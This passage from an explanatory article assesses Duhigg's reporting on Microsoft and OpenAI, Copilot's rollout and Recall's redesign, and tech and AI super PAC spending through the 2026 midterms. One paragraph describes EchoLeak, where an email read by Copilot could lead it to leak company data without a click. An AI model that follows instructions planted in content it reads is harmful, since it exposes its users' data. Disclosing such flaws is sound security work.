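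OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft has fallen faster. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier and now used several. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, and investors such as SoftBank and Amazon were supplying capital on a scale that only Microsoft had offered in 2023.

### Other suppliers, and Microsoft's own models

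Microsoft also found alternatives to OpenAI's models. In September 2025 it began offering Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, starting with a research tool and the software customers use to build agents. That November Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft booked a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026. In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, Malik (2026) connected the end of exclusivity with Microsoft's growing use of competitors' models.

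Microsoft's own MAI models are a more limited substitute. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that the company had announced more than a dozen, including its first reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1. He said that in Excel a small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at much lower cost. GitHub Copilot users get the same small model but, in his words, still have "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic". Microsoft is thus replacing OpenAI in routine work, where price matters most, but still buys the strongest models from outside. Nadella presented the arrangement as insurance, since "every model is substitutable".

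Scott's role became less visible. In March 2024 Nadella hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run a new division that took over the consumer Copilot and later built the MAI models. Scott remained chief technology officer, responsible for overall AI strategy and partnerships, but other executives now ran most of the products at the center of Duhigg's article. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024.

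The expectation that the partnership would stay central to both companies is about half right. Microsoft is still OpenAI's primary cloud provider and one of its largest shareholders, and OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest customers. But OpenAI no longer needs its financing to come from Microsoft, and Microsoft can run much of Copilot on its own models or other companies'. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI most as a buyer of its computing.

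In Duhigg's defense, the press accounts of his article contain no promise that the alliance would last. He described it at one moment, under a contract that already had an AGI clause capable of ending Microsoft's access. His reporting on the crisis also gave readers a reason to doubt that it would last, because Microsoft had been caught badly off guard and was likely to look for other suppliers.

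### Copilot's record

The expectation for Copilot was of gradual release, safety and wide use, and its record differs on each.

Microsoft did release the office Copilot in stages. After the trial with 20 businesses, it began selling to large companies in November 2023, with a minimum order of 300 seats, and dropped the minimum in January 2024. It nearly abandoned staged release with Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall took a picture of the user's screen every few seconds and stored it in a searchable archive, so that people could find anything they had seen before. Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to include it when the computers went on sale on 18 June, without first trying it on the volunteers who normally test Windows features.

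Security researchers obtained early versions and found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in an ordinary database. Malicious software running on the computer could copy it, including any messages or bank details that had appeared on the screen. On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on, encrypt the archive and require a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the launch. It redesigned Recall to isolate the archive from other programs, gave it to volunteer testers in November 2024 and released it to the public in April 2025.

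The bad design never reached ordinary customers, and the staged release that followed was the right one, so this can be read as a success for incremental deployment. But Microsoft adopted the stages only after outsiders had found the fault within weeks and embarrassed it. A company in the habit of releasing products carefully would have started with the volunteers, but Microsoft skipped a step when it was in a hurry, as it had with Bing.

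Copilot's safety record at work is better, but not perfect. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee an email that Copilot would later read, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. This kind of attack is hard to rule out because Copilot is useful only if it can read a worker's mail and files. Small early trials are unlikely to reveal it, since few attackers target a product that few people have.

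Businesses adopted Copilot slowly at first and then quickly. Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2026, more than two years after it went on sale, and over 30 million in July. That is still only about one in fifteen of the more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats that businesses pay for. At the original list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year before discounts, less than half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in fiscal 2026.

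Paid seats also measure what employers buy, and employees may leave them unused. Nadella said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams", but he gave no count of active users. Some customers had bought on a scale that suggests more than curiosity. NHS England, for example, was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which, he said, it saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. All of these claims come from Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Some of the growth in paid seats also probably came through E7, a new suite that bundles Copilot with other software and sold millions of seats in its first two months.

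Programmers adopted their assistant, GitHub Copilot, more readily, and it had 50 million users by July 2026. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summary, the assistant's growth helped Microsoft's business cloud beat expectations in the next quarter, despite weaker sales of some standalone office products.

The expectation has therefore been met for user numbers and for the release of the office product, but not for the release of Recall, and only partly for safety. It took longer than a reader in December 2023 would have guessed. There is also little sign that gradual release won people over. Microsoft had been selling the office Copilot for more than two years before the surge of 2026, and by then it had better models, agents that could carry out whole tasks, and a new bundle to sell.

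## Did tech lobbying develop as his October 2024 article said it would?

Duhigg published "Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster" in October 2024, a month before the US elections. According to the summary in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, technology companies had taken lobbying seriously since the government's 1990s antitrust case against Microsoft but had only recently begun trying to influence who won elections. Duhigg traced this change largely through one strategist, Chris Lehane.

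Lehane learned his trade in Bill Clinton's White House, where he helped manage scandals. He joined Airbnb in 2015, shortly before San Francisco voted on a measure to restrict short-term rentals. The company spent about $8 million opposing it and organized its hosts and guests as a voting bloc, and the measure failed. Lehane later joined a crypto investment firm and the board of Coinbase, a large crypto exchange. By October 2024 he was OpenAI's vice president for global affairs.

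### The method

Duhigg's main example was Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A former Coinbase employee told Duhigg that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto: "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection."

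Fairshake collects far more money than any one race needs, makes sure politicians know about it, and then spends heavily on a few races. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. The ads questioned her honesty about corporate donations and did not mention crypto, an issue few voters cared about. Porter came third in the March primary and missed the general election. Other politicians could then see what might happen to them, including hundreds Fairshake would never have to spend money against. This can work even if the target isn't a real opponent of the industry. NextDraft's *SuperPac of Wolves* said the industry was often wrong about who opposed it, and that the goal was to scare everyone else.

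It is doubtful that Fairshake caused Porter's defeat. Adam Schiff, the front-runner, had more money than she did and ran ads that raised the profile of a Republican, Steve Garvey, who took the second place on the November ballot. But the threat works as long as other politicians believe that Fairshake defeated her.

Duhigg thought the industry could draw power from its users' votes as well as from the ads its money could buy. Lehane told him that unions and parties are strong because they can turn out large numbers of voters, and the big internet platforms have far more users than either has members. Airbnb's hosts had a reason to vote because their income was at stake. It is harder to see why a chatbot's users would vote to protect its maker, and there is little sign that AI companies organized their users in 2026.

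Duhigg wrote about organizing again in 2026, in an article on what Democrats could learn from Donald Trump's movement. He discussed it on a New Yorker podcast episode, *What the Democrats Can Learn from MAGA*, about why short bursts of mobilization often fail to produce lasting power. In the fall of 2025, he had joined the writers Cal Newport and Anna Wiener on a panel at the magazine's festival, where they compared Silicon Valley's claims for AI with what it could do at the time. The magazine released the panel that December as *How Should We Approach A.I. in 2026?*

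The lobbying article was more explicit about the future than the one on Microsoft. Duhigg thought it likely that "in the coming decades" the industry's efforts would affect presidential races, control of Congress and the regulation of AI. This is close to a forecast, though a cautious one, and only part of it can be tested after two years. He was bolder about the present, writing that the industry was already using its power "to bully, cajole, and remake the nation as it sees fit". KQED's *How Silicon Valley Became the ‘New Lobbying Monster’* used that line to introduce an interview with him.

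### Crypto's two elections

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections. It spent the most against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. After he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

The crypto industry got a law it wanted on 18 July 2025, when Trump signed the GENIUS Act. The act created the first federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. CNBC described the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. That spending plausibly influenced the 18 Democratic senators who voted for the bill several months after Brown's defeat. It explains less of the Republican support, because Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto. Since his party controlled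 both houses, Congress would probably have passed a similar law anyway, perhaps with fewer Democratic votes.

Fairshake also cited its record in 2024, when it said 91% of the candidates it backed won. The technology writer Molly White argues that this figure means little. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), she describes a strategy of giving fairly small sums to candidates almost certain to win, which rewards friends and improves the average. She reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that Stand With Crypto, a related group with links to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, of whom 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

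The 2026 midterms were a harder test, since Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had ever spent on one race, and he won. Fairshake still claimed winners in 86 of its 93 races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed the losing side.

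These results weaken the idea that Fairshake can end careers at will, but they don't show that its money was useless. Democrats won control of Congress that night, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. By the next morning, news organizations had called twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. The groups' candidates had lost nine of them, and all nine were Republicans. Some of those Republicans would have lost with any amount of help. Brown faced a similar disadvantage in 2024, when he ran in a state that Trump carried easily. The national swing probably mattered more than Fairshake in both of Brown's races.

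Crypto did better in primaries, where ads may matter more because voters cannot choose by party. Its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. But Fairshake also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois and then the seat.

### AI companies copy Fairshake

AI investors adopted the method within a year of Duhigg's article. Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm also funded Fairshake, gave it $25 million each. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April the network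 had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can reward allies in either party.

Meta concentrated on state politics, where legislators were writing most of the AI rules. It put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into another for California.

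Unlike the crypto industry, the AI industry also funded its own opposition. Public First, a network led by two former members of Congress, favors stronger safeguards and defends state laws. Its nonprofit had raised $80 million by June 2026 and has received $40 million in all from Anthropic, according to Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, as Sledge (2026) noted in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but by covering other costs, that money can still free up the group's remaining funds for campaigns. Donors to a smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, included current and former OpenAI employees.

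Like Fairshake, both sides said little about their own issue. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, collected more than 175 ads by AI super PACs, and most did not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an arm of Leading the Future promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". In Illinois, the ads promised that candidates would fight Trump. Matt Brown (2026) of the Associated Press found in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the AI and crypto industries mostly lost there and that their spending itself became an issue.

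By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and one had lost. Public First had lost one race out of 11. As with Fairshake, these records reflect the choice of candidates more than the effect of the money. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

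Alex Bores was the exception, and the closest parallel to Porter among Leading the Future's targets. As a New York state assemblyman, he had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of powerful AI models, and he was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while pro-regulation groups spent nearly $19 million for him, most of it from Public First. He lost the June primary by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

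Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the group gained very little else. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous. Calvin was hardly neutral, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result either. Public First cannot claim much from the race, since Bores was its candidate and lost despite the larger sum spent supporting him. Lasher had been expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor.

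Bores's loss could discourage a legislator from sponsoring an AI bill. Unlike Porter's defeat, though, it also offered some encouragement, because Bores came close and received more than twice as much support as opposition.

After New York, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The losing bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Estimates of AI groups' spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's successes included the re-election of the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whose opponent had Public First's support. Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman,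 Gabe Evans, who lost. Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Some donors had already lost confidence. According to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, Meta's committees refunded $25 million of the company's $65 million during the summer, and Brockman reportedly canceled another $25 million gift. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

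### What happened to the laws

The industry suffered its worst defeat in Congress on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future launched the following month, so the vote isn't a test of its methods. But it counts against Duhigg's description of an industry that could remake the country as it wished, because large technology companies had supported the ban and only one senator voted to keep it.

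States then went ahead with their own AI laws. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly out of concern that it would stifle innovation. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it in December 2025. These changes brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version but kept campaigning against Bores for having wanted the stronger one.

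The companies therefore failed to prevent these laws but got milder ones. Ordinary lobbying of two governors could explain why the laws were milder. Fear of super PACs may have contributed in New York, since Leading the Future had announced in November that it would target Bores, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced Hochul.

Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override those laws by itself, and by July 2026 Republicans in Congress had tried several times to override them and failed. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate in June.

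The industry may still get a national standard from a Democratic Congress, though on different terms. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", meaning overriding state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Until Congress passes one, companies that want few rules benefit from the delay. In September 2026 the heads of leading technology firms signed Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact that relies on them to police themselves.

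Duhigg was right that AI companies would try to influence regulation through elections, and about the method they would use. His article gave less reason to expect the method to work so poorly. He had studied it in crypto, where the industry was united and most voters were indifferent. AI companies disagreed about regulation and financed both sides, and many people had strong feelings about data centers. On the day of the midterms, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters cared less about AI as a whole, which ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in one large survey that Rogelberg cited. But an opponent could tie a candidate to a data center and then campaign against the industry's money.
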